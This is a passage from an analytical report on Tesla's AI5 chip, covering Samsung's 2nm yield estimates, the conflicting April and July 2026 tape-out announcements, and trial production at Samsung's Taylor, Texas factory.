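If 60 per cent is the yield of AI5 itself, *D* is −ln(0.6) ÷ 4.29, or 0.12 defects per square cm. If it is the yield of a phone chip of 100 square mm, *D* is −ln(0.6) ÷ 1, or 0.51 defects per square cm, and the yield of AI5 would be e^(−0.51 × 4.29), or about 11 per cent.

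Electrek notes that Musk wants several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards on hand before Tesla switches car production to the new chip. The table uses 300,000 chips as an example and a wafer price of $20,000, which TrendForce reported in 2025 as Samsung's 2nm price.

| | 60% is the yield of AI5 | 60% is the yield of a 100 square mm phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per square cm | 0.12 | 0.51 |
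| Yield of AI5 | 60% | 11% |
| Good AI5 chips per wafer | 79 | 15 |
| Wafers for 300,000 chips | About 3,800 | About 20,000 |
| Wafer cost per good chip | About $250 | About $1,350 |

The difference of roughly 16,000 wafers would cost more than $300 million. For AI5 to reach a yield of 60 per cent, a 100 square mm phone chip on the same line would have to reach about 89 per cent.

By the same formula, the reported rise in the phone chip's yield from 30 to 60 per cent means that the defect density has fallen from 1.20 to 0.51 per square cm. That would increase the average number of good AI5 chips per wafer from less than one to 15, almost a twentyfold gain.

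Two of the assumptions probably make the 11 per cent estimate too low. The Exynos 2600 may be larger than 100 square mm. At 140 square mm, the same 60 per cent yield would imply about 21 per cent for AI5. Defects also tend to cluster, so one die may have several while its neighbours have none. A common formula that allows for this is *Y* = (1 + *AD*/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2 and the phone chip again at 100 square mm, AI5's yield would be about 20 per cent, or 26 good chips per wafer, still far below the phone chip's 60 per cent.

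### Spare circuits

A die with a flaw can still work. Designers normally add a few spare rows and columns to each block of on-chip memory. If the test machine finds a faulty row, it permanently sets tiny fuses on the chip so that requests for that row go to a spare one, and software runs as it would on a flawless chip.

Designers can protect repeated computing units in a similar way. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but its fastest version is sold with 132 switched on, so Nvidia can still sell a die with several bad blocks. AI5 should suit this method because neural accelerators consist largely of identical arithmetic units and memory. Tesla could add spare units or set the official specification below the full number of units.

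Suppose that spares can repair any defect in 60 per cent of AI5's area, and that no die has more defects there than its spares can repair. Only the other 40 per cent, or 1.72 square cm, must be free of defects. At 0.51 defects per square cm, the yield rises from 11 to about 42 per cent. Samsung would get about 55 usable chips from a wafer and need about 5,500 wafers to make 300,000 chips.

That is an optimistic case. Spares take up area and do not fix flaws in the wiring or control circuits that the whole chip shares. Phone chips also have spare memory, so a reported 60 per cent probably already includes some repairs. AI5 would improve on the 11 per cent only to the extent that it has more protection against defects than the phone chip. Tesla has not disclosed how many spare circuits AI5 contains or how many working units it requires.

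The press also reports yield thresholds for mass production without giving a die size. Dataconomy and Electrek put the threshold at 60 per cent, and DealSite puts it at 70 per cent or more. At 0.51 defects per square cm, a 20 square mm watch chip would yield 90 per cent and pass both thresholds, while AI5 without extra spares would fail both. PhoneArena gives 60 to 70 per cent for TSMC's 2nm process. Samsung's reported 60 per cent would be close behind only if both companies' figures refer to dies of similar size and count the same tests.

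## April to July 2026: the two tape-out announcements

Samsung cannot measure AI5's yield until it has made AI5 wafers, and it cannot make them without a finished layout. The public evidence for when Samsung had that layout comes mainly from two social-media posts, one by Musk in April 2026 and one by a Samsung engineer in July. The posts are hard to reconcile because Musk's included a photograph of a packaged chip with a date code earlier than either post.

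### 15 April: Musk's post

Musk announced the tape-out on X at 3:21 a.m. on 15 April, writing "Congrats to the @Tesla_AI chip design team on taping out AI5!", according to Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026). He also thanked TSMC and Samsung "for your support in bringing this chip to production" and predicted that AI5 would be one of the most-produced AI chips ever. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* reported that he had tagged Taiwan Semiconductor, a maker of simple electronic components, instead of TSMC.

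The photograph showed the AI5 module, with the marking "KR 2613" at the bottom right. Musk did not say which foundry had made the chip, which process it had used, or whether Tesla had taped out one layout or two.

Some reporters assumed these details. Shaik took the post to mean that Samsung had completed a tape-out, and Nam later wrote that Tesla had taped out the design to both foundries, but Musk had only thanked them. Nam and Electrek also wrote that Musk said in April that the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". He said this in November 2025, and in March 2026 Sri's *Elon Musk Agrees Tesla AI5 Is 'Golden Key'* reported his comments about two versions. The remark is therefore not evidence that both foundries had a finished layout in April.

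Tesla gave slightly more detail the following week. Its first-quarter update, which EVwire quoted, listed "Completed final chip design of AI5" as an April achievement. On the results call, an investor asked how Tesla had finished the tape-out early. Musk replied that the team had worked every weekend for six months, including holidays, and had found no major mistakes that would have delayed it, "at least that we're aware of" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). His answer was about errors that engineers catch before a tape-out, so it does not show whether the finished chips work.

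Shaik reported that the tape-out came 45 days ahead of schedule, but Tesla has not published that schedule. The chip was late compared with Musk's public promises, and Electrek put the delay at nearly two years.

Forecasts of when production would start differed by up to a year. Shaik thought mass production could begin in the second half of 2026, and Mujtaba expected high volumes in late 2026 or early 2027. Electrek allowed 12 to 18 months for the remaining steps and expected volume production in mid-2027. The ordinary steps from tape-out to volume production take 46 to 75 weeks. If the April date is the right starting point, volume production would begin between March and September 2027, which makes Electrek's forecast the most realistic.

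### 11 July: James Kim's post

On 11 July, Juurikas of the electric-vehicle news site EVwire reported that James Kim, who has worked at Samsung Foundry for 18 years, had announced a Samsung tape-out on LinkedIn. Kim wrote that "the Tesla-Samsung AI5 chip has reached tape-out", that Samsung would make it at Taylor "using our latest 2nm process", and that it would "soon be integrated into Tesla's newest products". He did not give the date of the tape-out or say whether it was Samsung's first for AI5.

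Kim deleted the post after the press reported on it. Juurikas, who had published a screenshot, guessed that either Samsung's publicity staff had not been ready to announce the tape-out or Tesla had asked for silence. When Nam asked about the post, Samsung declined to comment on matters related to its customers.

Other outlets then described the same post with different degrees of certainty. *Tesla's AI5 chip design finalized and is ready to enter production* (Ro, 2026) said that Samsung had "officially confirmed" the tape-out. *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* (Wang, 2026) used "reportedly", which was more accurate because Samsung as a company had confirmed nothing.

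Kim's "soon" may also mislead, since volume production normally comes about a year or more after tape-out. Juurikas expected samples late in 2026 and volume production in the middle or second half of 2027. He thought Tesla would probably not put the chip in a meaningful number of cars until 2028, because it wants several hundred thousand finished boards in stock first.

### Why the 2nm process was a surprise

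Many observers had expected AI6 to be the first Tesla chip made on Samsung's 2nm process. In July 2025, Musk had reserved the Taylor factory for AI6, and TSMC was the only planned manufacturer of AI5. A SemiWiki forum user wrote that month that AI5 would be made on TSMC's 3nm process.

After Samsung joined the project in October 2025, several outlets assumed its version would also be 3nm. In November, The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla Recruiting Engineers for Hwaseong Plant* described a 3nm AI5 and a 2nm AI6. Shaik gave the same nodes in April 2026. The Tribune's *Tesla deepens chip push, AI6 to be built on Samsung's 2nm process*, relaying a Korea Herald report, also tied the 2nm process to AI6. Electrek had expected TSMC to make AI5 on a more mature process.

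Samsung's manufacturing record made it look less likely that AI5 would use 2nm. Press reports had blamed poor 2nm yields for delaying AI6 by about six months. If Tesla also used 2nm for AI5, the chip it needed sooner would face the same risk.

Korean press reports had already pointed to a 2nm-class process for AI5. TrendForce's *Tesla AI5 Reportedly Uses SK hynix Memory, Samsung LPDDR5X* (2026), published the day after Musk's April post, summarised a report in the Korean newspaper SEDaily that Samsung had developed a custom 2nm-class process, SF2T, for AI6 and had brought it forward for AI5. Samsung reportedly wanted to lock Tesla in, since a layout drawn for a custom process is expensive to move elsewhere. On 20 April The Korea Times' *Samsung's Taylor plant to begin operations, with Tesla chips ready for fabrication* (2026) also described preparations to make Tesla's chips at Taylor on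 2nm. Financial News (2026) gave only "2–3 nanometer-class processes" for AI5 and AI6 together.

Kim's post therefore supported an existing report. It also gave the 2nm claim a named source, a Samsung engineer. TrendForce's summary of SEDaily had attributed the claim only to the company.

SEDaily's report is also some evidence that AI5 uses SF2T, and Juurikas names the same process. But Kim wrote only "our latest 2nm process", which could equally mean SF2P. According to TrendForce, SEDaily also wrote that TSMC had made almost all of Tesla's main self-driving chips, which is a basic error because Samsung had made both Hardware 3 and AI4.

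### The age of the chip in the photograph

"KR" is a common abbreviation for Korea, and "2613" almost certainly means the 13th week of 2026, 23 to 29 March. The date code on a chip's package usually records when the package was assembled, and Tom's Hardware read it that way. Nam and The Korea Times described it more broadly as the week Samsung manufactured the prototype.

Mujtaba took it to be the week of the tape-out. That is very unlikely, because Musk's post came only about three weeks later, and in that time a foundry would have had to make the masks, process the wafers and package the chip. Even the 15 days that Rapidus has promised for a priority lot cover only the wafer processing.

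The tape-out Musk announced in April cannot have produced the chip either, if Tesla completed that tape-out in April, as its quarterly update implies. Someone must have sent an earlier layout to a foundry. The table estimates when this happened by counting back from 26 March, the middle of the week in the chip's date code.

| Assumption | Time from tape-out to sample | Date of the earlier tape-out |
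|---|---|---|
| Priority treatment, faster case | 8 weeks | Late January 2026 |
| Priority treatment, slower case | 12 weeks | Early January 2026 |
| Ordinary queue, faster case | 27 weeks | Mid-September 2025 |
| Ordinary queue, slower case | 41 weeks | Mid-June 2025 |

The ordinary times cover mask making, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing. The priority times are the 8 to 12 weeks that Wong and colleagues give for first silicon. Companies usually pay for faster processing of their first samples, so a date between September 2025 and January 2026 is the most plausible.

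Musk's statements fit poorly with this range. In October 2025 he said he was still working on the design with the chip team at weekends, and in January 2026, according to Electrek, he said it was "almost done". The photographed chip may therefore contain an earlier version of the design than the one Tesla finished in April. Alternatively, it may contain the same version, if Tesla taped it out soon after Musk's January remark and announced it only after receiving the chips. In that case, Tesla's quarterly update gave the month of the announcement, not the tape-out.

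### Competing explanations

The press has given three accounts of what happened. In all three, Samsung had a finished layout by July, but they differ on where the photographed chip came from and what Musk was announcing in April.

| Account | Photographed chip | Musk's April announcement | Kim's July announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Maker unknown | Probably TSMC's version | Samsung's version, months later |
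| Juurikas | Early Samsung prototype | Tesla's main design | Samsung's own layout |
| Nam and Electrek | Samsung prototype from Korea | Tesla's design, for both foundries | Samsung's layout for its own process |

In July, Tom's Hardware inferred from the dates of the two announcements that the TSMC version had "apparently" taped out several months before Samsung's. TSMC had been working on AI5 for longer, because Tesla first chose it as the sole manufacturer and brought in Samsung later. A TSMC tape-out in late 2025 or January 2026 would also have left enough time to make the photographed chip.

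The Korean marking does not rule this out. Dies are often packaged in a different country from the one where they were made, and AMD, for example, has printed both countries on its processors. Amkor, an American packaging company, has large factories in South Korea and handles dies from several foundries. The module also contains memory from SK hynix, a Korean company, so Tesla would have had a practical reason to assemble it there.

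Neither Musk nor TSMC has said that the April announcement concerned TSMC's version, which weakens this account. Even if it did, either the photographed chip came from an earlier TSMC layout than the one Tesla says it finished in April, or Tesla's date is wrong. Tom's Hardware itself said in April that it did not know which foundry had made the sample.

**Tesla finished one design and each foundry then made its own version.** Juurikas argues that Musk was celebrating the completed common design and that Kim was announcing Samsung's layout of it. Ro gives a similar explanation. This account fits Tesla's phrase "final chip design" and Kim's description of several months of work with Tesla's engineers. The two posts were about 12 weeks apart, which is very little time to lay out a chip of this size from scratch. The timing is more plausible if Samsung started with unfinished versions of the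 logic, as layout teams normally do.

The word "tape-out" doesn't fit this account well, because a tape-out file fits only one foundry's process, and chip engineers would normally call the completion of the shared code a logic freeze or a design handoff. Musk has used "finished design" loosely before, so he could have used "taping out" loosely as well. But Juurikas also describes the photographed chip as an early Samsung prototype without explaining how Samsung could have made it before either tape-out.

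If Juurikas is right, the April announcement does not show that TSMC had a finished layout. The apparent lag of about three months between TSMC's version and Samsung's would then reflect only the dates of the two posts, and Samsung's version may have come first.

**Samsung made a prototype in Korea.** Nam, The Korea Times and Electrek all interpret the "KR 2613" marking this way. TrendForce cited a report in the newspaper Hankyung that the prototype had been confirmed as coming from a Samsung line in South Korea, but did not say who had confirmed it. TrendForce also cited SEDaily, which relied on the marking.

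Other evidence supports a Korean prototype. The Asia Business Daily reported that, at the shareholder meeting on 6 November 2025, Musk named Samsung's Korean plants among the places where AI5 would be made. Tesla was also hiring chip designers to work in Hwaseong, where Samsung has 3nm and 2nm lines. In the job advertisement, Tesla asked for people who could coordinate with the foundry "to resolve process issues". The Taylor factory was not yet running, so a Korean line was the obvious place for Samsung to make early samples.

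A Samsung prototype is possible, but only if Tesla and Samsung had already been working on it privately or were willing to pay for unusual speed. Musk announced Samsung's role on 22 October 2025, only 22 weeks before the week in the date code. An ordinary chip takes at least 27 weeks from tape-out to sample, not counting layout. If priority fabrication took 8 weeks, Samsung would have had about 14 weeks to complete the layout, starting on the day of the announcement. It probably started earlier, because companies normally evaluate a foundry before they announce a change of plan.

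This account also requires an additional Samsung tape-out, because a layout taped out in July cannot have produced a chip in March. One Electrek article says samples were "already coming out" of Samsung's Korean lines, but also treats Kim's post as a sign that Samsung was now ready to produce silicon. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different layouts.

### Why Samsung might have taped out twice

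The simplest explanation for two announcements would be that the second was for a corrected design. If Samsung had samples in late March, Tesla's engineers had about 15 weeks to test them and change the layout before Kim's post. That is enough time for a modest revision, and most chips need at least one. However, Kim wrote that the chip "has reached tape-out", which sounds more like a first tape-out than a correction.

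Samsung may also have made the prototype on a different process. A 3nm prototype would match what was expected in November 2025, and the July announcement would then refer to a new layout for 2nm. Samsung's first 2nm process is a refinement of its 3nm technology, so the change would have been easier than a move between foundries, though it would still have required new masks. However, SEDaily's report that AI5 already used SF2T in April is evidence against a 3nm prototype.

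A third possibility is that the photographed module contains a test chip or a non-working die. Engineers build such modules to check heat, wiring and mechanical strength before the real processor is available. Musk did not show the module running or publish any measurements from it, so this remains possible. Presenting such a part as AI5 would be odd, but this explanation would resolve most of the conflict between the dates.

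Moving production from South Korea to Taylor, Texas, would not by itself explain a second tape-out. If the two factories ran the same version of the process, Samsung could use the same layout at both, although it would have to qualify the chip again at Taylor.

The Korean marking is some evidence that Samsung, not TSMC, made the photographed chip, because Samsung's dies are more likely to be packaged in South Korea. Samsung's late start on AI5 is about equally strong evidence against this, so the maker remains unknown. It is much clearer that at least one earlier layout, or a test version of it, existed before Tesla announced the final design.

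What the module contained matters for the production schedule. The TSMC and Samsung versions share the same logic, so a working sample from either foundry would have given Tesla about 15 weeks to find errors in that logic before Samsung's tape-out became public. Samsung's version would then be less likely to need a major correction than if the module contained only a test die.

### What would settle the question

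Tesla, Samsung or TSMC could settle who made the photographed chip, and on which process, with a short statement. None has a strong reason to issue one, because Tesla would reveal details about its suppliers and each foundry has to protect its customer's information.

A teardown could identify the process independently. An analyst would cut through a die and examine its transistors with an electron microscope. Fins would point to TSMC's 3nm process, while stacked sheets would point to Samsung. Samsung's 3nm and 2nm processes both use sheets, so distinguishing between them would require measuring the transistors and wires. Designers often put a revision code in a metal layer, and that code could show whether the chip was a first version or a corrected one.

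Only Tesla and its suppliers are likely to have the April samples, so analysts will probably have to wait until they can buy a robot or computer board containing AI5. A teardown would confirm how Samsung or TSMC makes the production chip, but it might not explain Musk's photograph, because the chip shown there may differ from the production version.

The date of Samsung's next samples would be useful evidence in the meantime. Counting from 11 July, the first ones would arrive between early September and early October 2026 if Samsung prioritized the chip. In an ordinary queue, they would take until at least mid-January 2027. If Samsung had working 2nm samples of AI5 before September, they almost certainly came from an earlier tape-out than the one Kim announced, unless that tape-out happened well before his post.

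### How strong the evidence for Samsung's tape-out is

Kim's post is good evidence that Samsung had taped out a 2nm version of AI5 by 11 July. He was in a position to know, wrote under his own name and gave specific details that his colleagues could check. He also had little to gain from inventing a milestone that his employer and its customer could immediately deny.

The deletion does not greatly weaken this evidence. Kim might have deleted the post because it was inaccurate, but he would have had as much reason to delete an accurate post that disclosed a customer's confidential information. Samsung's refusal to comment does not show which explanation is right, because the company cited a general policy.

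The news reports add little evidence because they all rely on Kim's post. Nam attributed the story to "industry officials", and Financial News (2026) cited "industry sources", but the tape-out details in both came from the post. Tom's Hardware found it through Sawyer Merritt, who regularly writes about Tesla on X. The reports are also weak evidence for anything Kim did not state, such as the yield or the exact version of the process.

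Tesla next discussed AI5 in public on its 22 July results call, where it neither confirmed nor corrected the post. According to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026), Musk thanked TSMC, Samsung and Micron when he gave his mid-2027 target. Tesla's head of supply chain said Samsung's new capacity would be heavily directed towards Tesla's future projects. These remarks fit Kim's account of AI5 at Taylor but do not mention the tape-out.

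Later reports gave more support to the 2nm claim. Design & Reuse's headline, *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus*, describes the start of production, which requires a finished layout. The roadmap slides that appeared in November also list a 2nm-class process for Samsung's version. Neither the headline nor the slides identify the foundry that made the chip marked "KR 2613".

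## August to December 2026: trial production at Taylor

Samsung's next step after the tape-out was to make AI5 wafers at Taylor, a factory that had never shipped a chip. In mid-September 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that this work had begun. Two months later The Korea Herald reported that the factory would not start trial operations until December. The start date matters because Musk wants volume production by the middle of 2027.

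### How Samsung came to have an empty factory in Texas

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, according to *삼성전자 테일러 공장 반도체 대량 양산, 내년으로 연기* (2026), a Korea JoongAng Daily report on the factory's delays. Samsung broke ground a year later with an initial budget of $17 billion and planned to open the fab in October 2024. The Korea Times attributes the missed opening to trouble securing orders. Chipmaking machines lose value quickly, so Samsung had little reason to install them before it had customers. Financial News reported that Samsung also withdrew some of its staff.

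The US government agreed to pay part of the cost under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In April 2024 the Commerce Department provisionally offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion. It reduced this to $4.745 billion in the final award that December, after Samsung cut its planned investment in Texas from more than $40 billion to about $37 billion. The $37 billion covers two fabs in Taylor and work at Samsung's older site in Austin, though press reports often give it as the cost of the first Taylor fab alone.

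By April 2025 there were rumours that the Taylor fab would be delayed until 2027. Samsung told the Austin television station KXAN that it still aimed to start by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Dismisses Taylor Fab Delay Rumors* (2025). The Tesla contract followed in July, and Samsung has kept the end-of-2026 target since.

The building was far from ready in early 2026. The city of Taylor had set Samsung a target of completing 6 million square feet by the end of the year. In March, SamMobile (2026) reported that the city had issued a temporary certificate of occupancy for about 88,000 square feet, or 1.5 per cent of that area. Samsung planned to begin testing its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines there that month. It moved in other major equipment from April and scheduled an installation ceremony for 24 April. Bloomingbit's *Samsung's Texas Taylor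 Fab Nears Startup* named AI5 and AI6 as the first products.

Samsung is aiming for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor, Texas Fab Could Herald a Breakthrough for the Chipmaker*. That would be ample for Tesla. At a 60 per cent yield, 300,000 AI5 chips would take about 3,800 wafers, or 8 per cent of one month's capacity. Even at an 11 per cent yield, they would take 40 per cent. But a new fab normally reaches full capacity in stages, as the company installs and tunes more machines.

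Tesla will also have to share the factory. *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that customers had reserved all of the factory's capacity. If so, Tesla could not easily get extra wafers to make up for a poor yield, unless it had reserved a generous share at the start.

### The September report

The Seoul Economic Daily reported on 15 September, citing chip industry sources, that Taylor had recently started processing 2nm wafers and had reached the prototype stage of AI5. According to IT之家, which summarised the report, Samsung had planned to start the factory in about November but brought the prototypes forward to check the yield sooner. It aimed to finish checks for mass production by the end of the year and supply Tesla in 2027. Shin (2026), in *Samsung Starts Tesla AI5 Prototype Production, Narrowing Gap with TSMC*,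 gave a similar account on 16 September. The two accounts are so close in date and content that they may well come from the same sources.

According to a second Chinese summary, 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026), Samsung started trial production early because its advanced foundry lines at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea were full and Tesla was asking for AI5 sooner.

The summaries disagree on when Taylor starts making AI5 chips for Tesla. IT之家 writes that some of Taylor's lines are already making the chips that Samsung will deliver in 2027, while 金融界 writes that those lines will start making AI5 for Tesla in 2027. Both say that Samsung had begun trial production, but only IT之家's wording suggests that Tesla could receive chips from the first wafers.

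A September start is possible, though tight. Photomasks for a leading-edge chip take 9 to 13 weeks, so counting from James Kim's post on 11 July, a full set would have been ready between 12 September and 10 October. Samsung could have started earlier if the tape-out came before the post, or if the fab began on the lower layers while mask makers finished the rest. Staffing plans also fit a September start. In July, Financial News reported that Samsung planned to send a second team from Korea by September to handle yield checks, mass production and quality.

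### What Samsung cannot test in Korea

Samsung has been making 2nm chips at Hwaseong since September 2025. If Samsung ran AI5 on that established line, it could learn whether the layout prints correctly, whether the chip works and how many dies are usable. It would still have to test whether Taylor's machines, building and staff can produce the same result.

A chip manufacturing process has thousands of steps, each with its own temperatures, gas flows and times. Two machines of the same model can give slightly different results with identical settings, so engineers run test wafers through each machine at Taylor, measure them and adjust the settings until the results match those in Korea. Small errors can also combine. If one machine deposits a layer slightly too thick and the next etches slightly too little, both may be within their limits, but some material that should have been removed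 will remain.

This is a particular risk for Samsung's stacked-sheet transistors. If the etch that clears the gaps between the sheets runs slightly slow in one machine, it can leave residue that inspection misses. An electrical test can reveal the fault, but only after the wafer has gone through many more steps.

Dust, impure water, vibration or a brief dip in the power supply at the plant can also ruin wafers, and operators new to the machines will make mistakes. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that Samsung was still recruiting in November for engineers in etching, metallisation and ion implantation, and for instructors to train new employees.

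Engineers usually find such problems in stages:

1. They test each machine on blank wafers.
2. They run short sequences of steps, which take days instead of months and show whether neighbouring machines work well together.
3. They make complete wafers, often with large blocks of memory. Every memory cell has an address, so a failed cell shows them where to look for the flaw.
4. They repeat complete runs over several weeks to see whether the yield is stable.

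Running complete wafers of a real product such as AI5 also reveals faults that a simple test pattern may miss. If Samsung runs the same layout in both countries, it can distinguish the factory's problems from the chip's. Suppose AI5 yields 60 per cent in Korea and 45 per cent at Taylor. With the simple formula for random defects and a die of 4.29 square cm, those yields correspond to 0.12 and 0.19 defects per square cm. The extra 0.07 would come from Taylor, so redesigning the chip would not fix it.

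Taylor's production lines may not exactly match the Korean ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung would use new production flows there, with pellicles for EUV lithography. A pellicle is a thin membrane that keeps dust off the photomask, where a speck would print the same flaw at every exposure. If the mask carries two AI5 dies side by side, one speck in a critical place can ruin half the chips on every wafer until someone finds it. Dust that lands on the pellicle is out of focus and does much less harm.

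The pellicle's drawback is that it blocks some of the light. EUV masks are mirrors, so the light passes through the pellicle twice. If the membrane lets through 90 per cent each time, the wafer receives 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) of the light it would get without a pellicle. The exposure must then last about 23 per cent longer, or the machine needs a stronger light source. Samsung has to find out in the trial run whether the gain in yield is worth the slower exposure.

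### September or December?

On 9 November, Free Press Journal published an agency summary of The Korea Herald's report. The Herald's industry sources expected trial operations to begin in mid-to-late December, after Samsung had finished installing equipment, setting up lines and checking performance. Samsung did not confirm the date. This appears to contradict the September report, because a factory that had been making AI5 prototypes for two months would already be in trial operation.

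The two reports could be describing trials of different sizes. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) describes trial runs "across" the fab, whereas IT之家 mentions only some of its lines. The press has used the word "trial" loosely before. In March, TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung's Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026) cited sources who said that trial operations had already started, although Samsung was only beginning to test lithography machines at that point.

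The September report may also have been premature. Financial News' *Samsung Begins Mass Production at U.S. Taylor Fab* (2026) stated on 16 April that mass production had "effectively begun". The ceremony for installing the equipment was still eight days away, so mass production in the ordinary sense had not begun. Reports of production at Taylor therefore need more support than unnamed industry sources.

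The most likely explanation is that Samsung started a small number of AI5 wafers in or around September and plans to test the whole factory in December. Finishing even one wafer requires at least one working machine for every type of step. A line with so few machines could produce prototypes, but a single breakdown would stop it, and it would give little idea of the yield at full speed.

The start date strongly affects the schedule. The table uses typical times for fabrication, packaging and testing, and assumes Samsung starts the production wafers only after AI5 passes qualification. The early dates allow one week for the stress test, and the late dates allow the six weeks that automotive chips need.

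| First AI5 wafers start at Taylor | First samples ready | First qualified production chips ready |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2026 | January to March 2027 | June to November 2027 |
| Mid-December 2026 | April to June 2027 | August 2027 to February 2028 |

Only a September start fits Musk's mid-2027 target without shortcuts, but Samsung has some available. Wafers in a busy fab spend much of their time waiting for machines, and a nearly empty fab has short queues. Samsung can also start production wafers before qualification ends. Samples from Korea would let Tesla test the design earlier, although the car industry's standard calls for new tests when production moves to another factory.

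Samsung's reported goal of finishing its checks by the end of 2026 looks ambitious even with a September start. In an ordinary queue, wafers that entered the line on 15 September would leave it between 22 December and early February, and would still need packaging. Samsung could meet the goal only by processing the wafers faster or defining the checks narrowly.

### The third-quarter results

Samsung's official target changed little during the autumn. On its 30 July results call, the company said that construction was going to plan and that the first Taylor fab would start operating in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to begin construction of 2nd chip fab in Texas* (2026). In late October, Samsung spokesperson Michele Glaze confirmed that the company expected the fab to be fully operational by the end of the year. Samsung has also said that output will increase in 2027, so "fully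 operational" must mean that the fab is ready to run, not that it is producing at full capacity.

EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) gave much the same schedule on 4 December, with full-scale production in early 2027. It also reported that Samsung had assigned all of the fab's planned capacity and that its foundry's revenue and profit had improved in the third quarter, partly because of 2nm orders. Those improvements cannot have come from selling chips made at Taylor.

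EconoTimes reports that Samsung will start depreciating Taylor's equipment, spreading its cost over five years of accounts, when it delivers chips from the factory to customers. If Samsung discloses when this starts, the disclosure may be better evidence than its press statements that Taylor has moved beyond prototypes.

On Tesla's 21 October call, Musk gave a new date for AI5, saying that Tesla planned to put the chip into its Optimus robot around April 2027, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). A translated transcript from Cailian Press, *特斯拉财报会* (财联社, 2026), gives the same month.

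Tesla would not need volume production for this. Musk said Tesla planned to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that would practise tasks and learn from each other. At one chip per robot, 20,000 robots need about 250 wafers if each wafer yields 79 good chips, or about 1,300 if each yields only 15. A trial line could make that many, and Tesla could begin the April work with far fewer. But if Taylor's first AI5 wafers start only in mid-December, its samples would arrive on 20 April at the earliest under the ordinary schedule. The first robots would then probably use chips from TSMC or Samsung's Korean lines.

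### TSMC's version and the Arizona factory

TSMC started on AI5 before Samsung, but little public information about its version has appeared since July. On the July call, Musk said Samsung and TSMC were spending tens of billions of dollars on AI computing capacity in Texas and Arizona, 황 reported. He was referring to the factories in general, so his remark does not show that TSMC has made AI5 in Arizona.

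TSMC is unlikely to have made AI5 chips in Arizona by December 2026, because its 3nm-class building there was not yet in production. In January 2026, TSMC said it would install equipment in the building during the year and begin high-volume production in the second half of 2027, so AI5 chips from Arizona would arrive around the end of 2027 or later.

Taiwan also restricts the export of TSMC's newest processes. *Samsung secures key operation approval for $37B Taylor factory* (2026), another Korea JoongAng Daily report, says this will keep TSMC's 2nm production in Taiwan until at least 2028. The restriction would not stop TSMC from making a 3nm AI5 in Arizona, but it means Tesla could not simply replace Samsung's version with a 2nm chip from TSMC's American factories.

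TSMC would have to make the first AI5 chips at its factories in Taiwan. Those factories have made 3nm chips for years, so AI5 would not have to wait for a new building, but larger customers are competing for the same scarce wafers, which leaves little room for Tesla's chip. Samsung has assigned capacity to Tesla, but in a factory it has yet to prove.

### Every date for volume production

Press reports disagreed about Taylor's schedule from the start of 2026. In January, Tesla North's *Inside Samsung's Massive Tesla AI Chip Factory* (2026), citing Sina Finance, reported that the EUV tests would support full-scale production of AI5 from the second half of the year. By March, the Korea JoongAng Daily's sources expected early 2027. The table lists the dates in order, some of which apply to AI5 from either foundry and others only to the Taylor factory.

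| When | Who | Date given | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Musk on X | 2027, with samples and perhaps a few units in 2026 | AI5 |
| January 2026 | Tesla North, from unnamed sources | From the second half of 2026 | AI5 at Taylor |
| By March 2026 | Musk on X, in the Korea JoongAng Daily | Around mid-2027 | AI5 |
| March 2026 | Korea JoongAng Daily's sources, in TrendForce | Early 2027 | Taylor |
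| March 2026 | SamMobile | Most likely early 2027 | Taylor |
| 16 April 2026 | Financial News | "Effectively begun" | Taylor |
| April 2026 | Shaik, Mujtaba and Electrek | Between the second half of 2026 and mid-2027 | AI5 |
| July 2026 | Juurikas | Middle or second half of 2027 | AI5 from Samsung |
| July 2026 | Samsung, in Electrek | Second half of 2027 | Tesla's AI chips at Taylor |
| July 2026 | Samsung, in TrendForce | Output to increase in 2027 | Taylor |
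| 22 July 2026 | Musk on Tesla's results call | Around mid-2027 | AI5 |
| September 2026 | Seoul Economic Daily's sources | Supply in 2027 | AI5 at Taylor |
| 9 November 2026 | The Korea Herald | 2027 | Taylor |
| November 2026 | Cailian Press's sources | Unlikely in 2027 | AI5, with TSMC's supply as the obstacle |
| 4 December 2026 | EconoTimes | Early 2027 | Taylor |

Musk has kept to mid-2027 since he first gave that date, which is unusual for AI5. Samsung's date, the second half of 2027, is slightly later and less precise. The two are compatible if TSMC delivers first, or if Musk is counting from the first large batches and Samsung from steady output. EconoTimes' "early 2027" is harder to reconcile with Samsung's date. It may refer to when the factory starts commercial work, for whichever customer's chip is ready.

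The press uses "production" for several stages. When Nam wrote in July 2026 that production would begin soon, the next step was starting the first wafers at Taylor. If Samsung started them in September, Nam's statement was accurate, but volume production could still be nine months or more away because fabrication, packaging, qualification and a second round of wafers for sale had to follow.

Putting AI5 in cars involves a further delay. According to Electrek, Musk has said that Tesla needs "several hundred thousand completed AI5 boards line side" (in stock next to the assembly line) before it can switch its car production to the chip. Tesla built 464,391 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,000 a day, so 300,000 boards would last about two months at one per car. That stock would protect car production if a batch of chips failed or a shipment came late.

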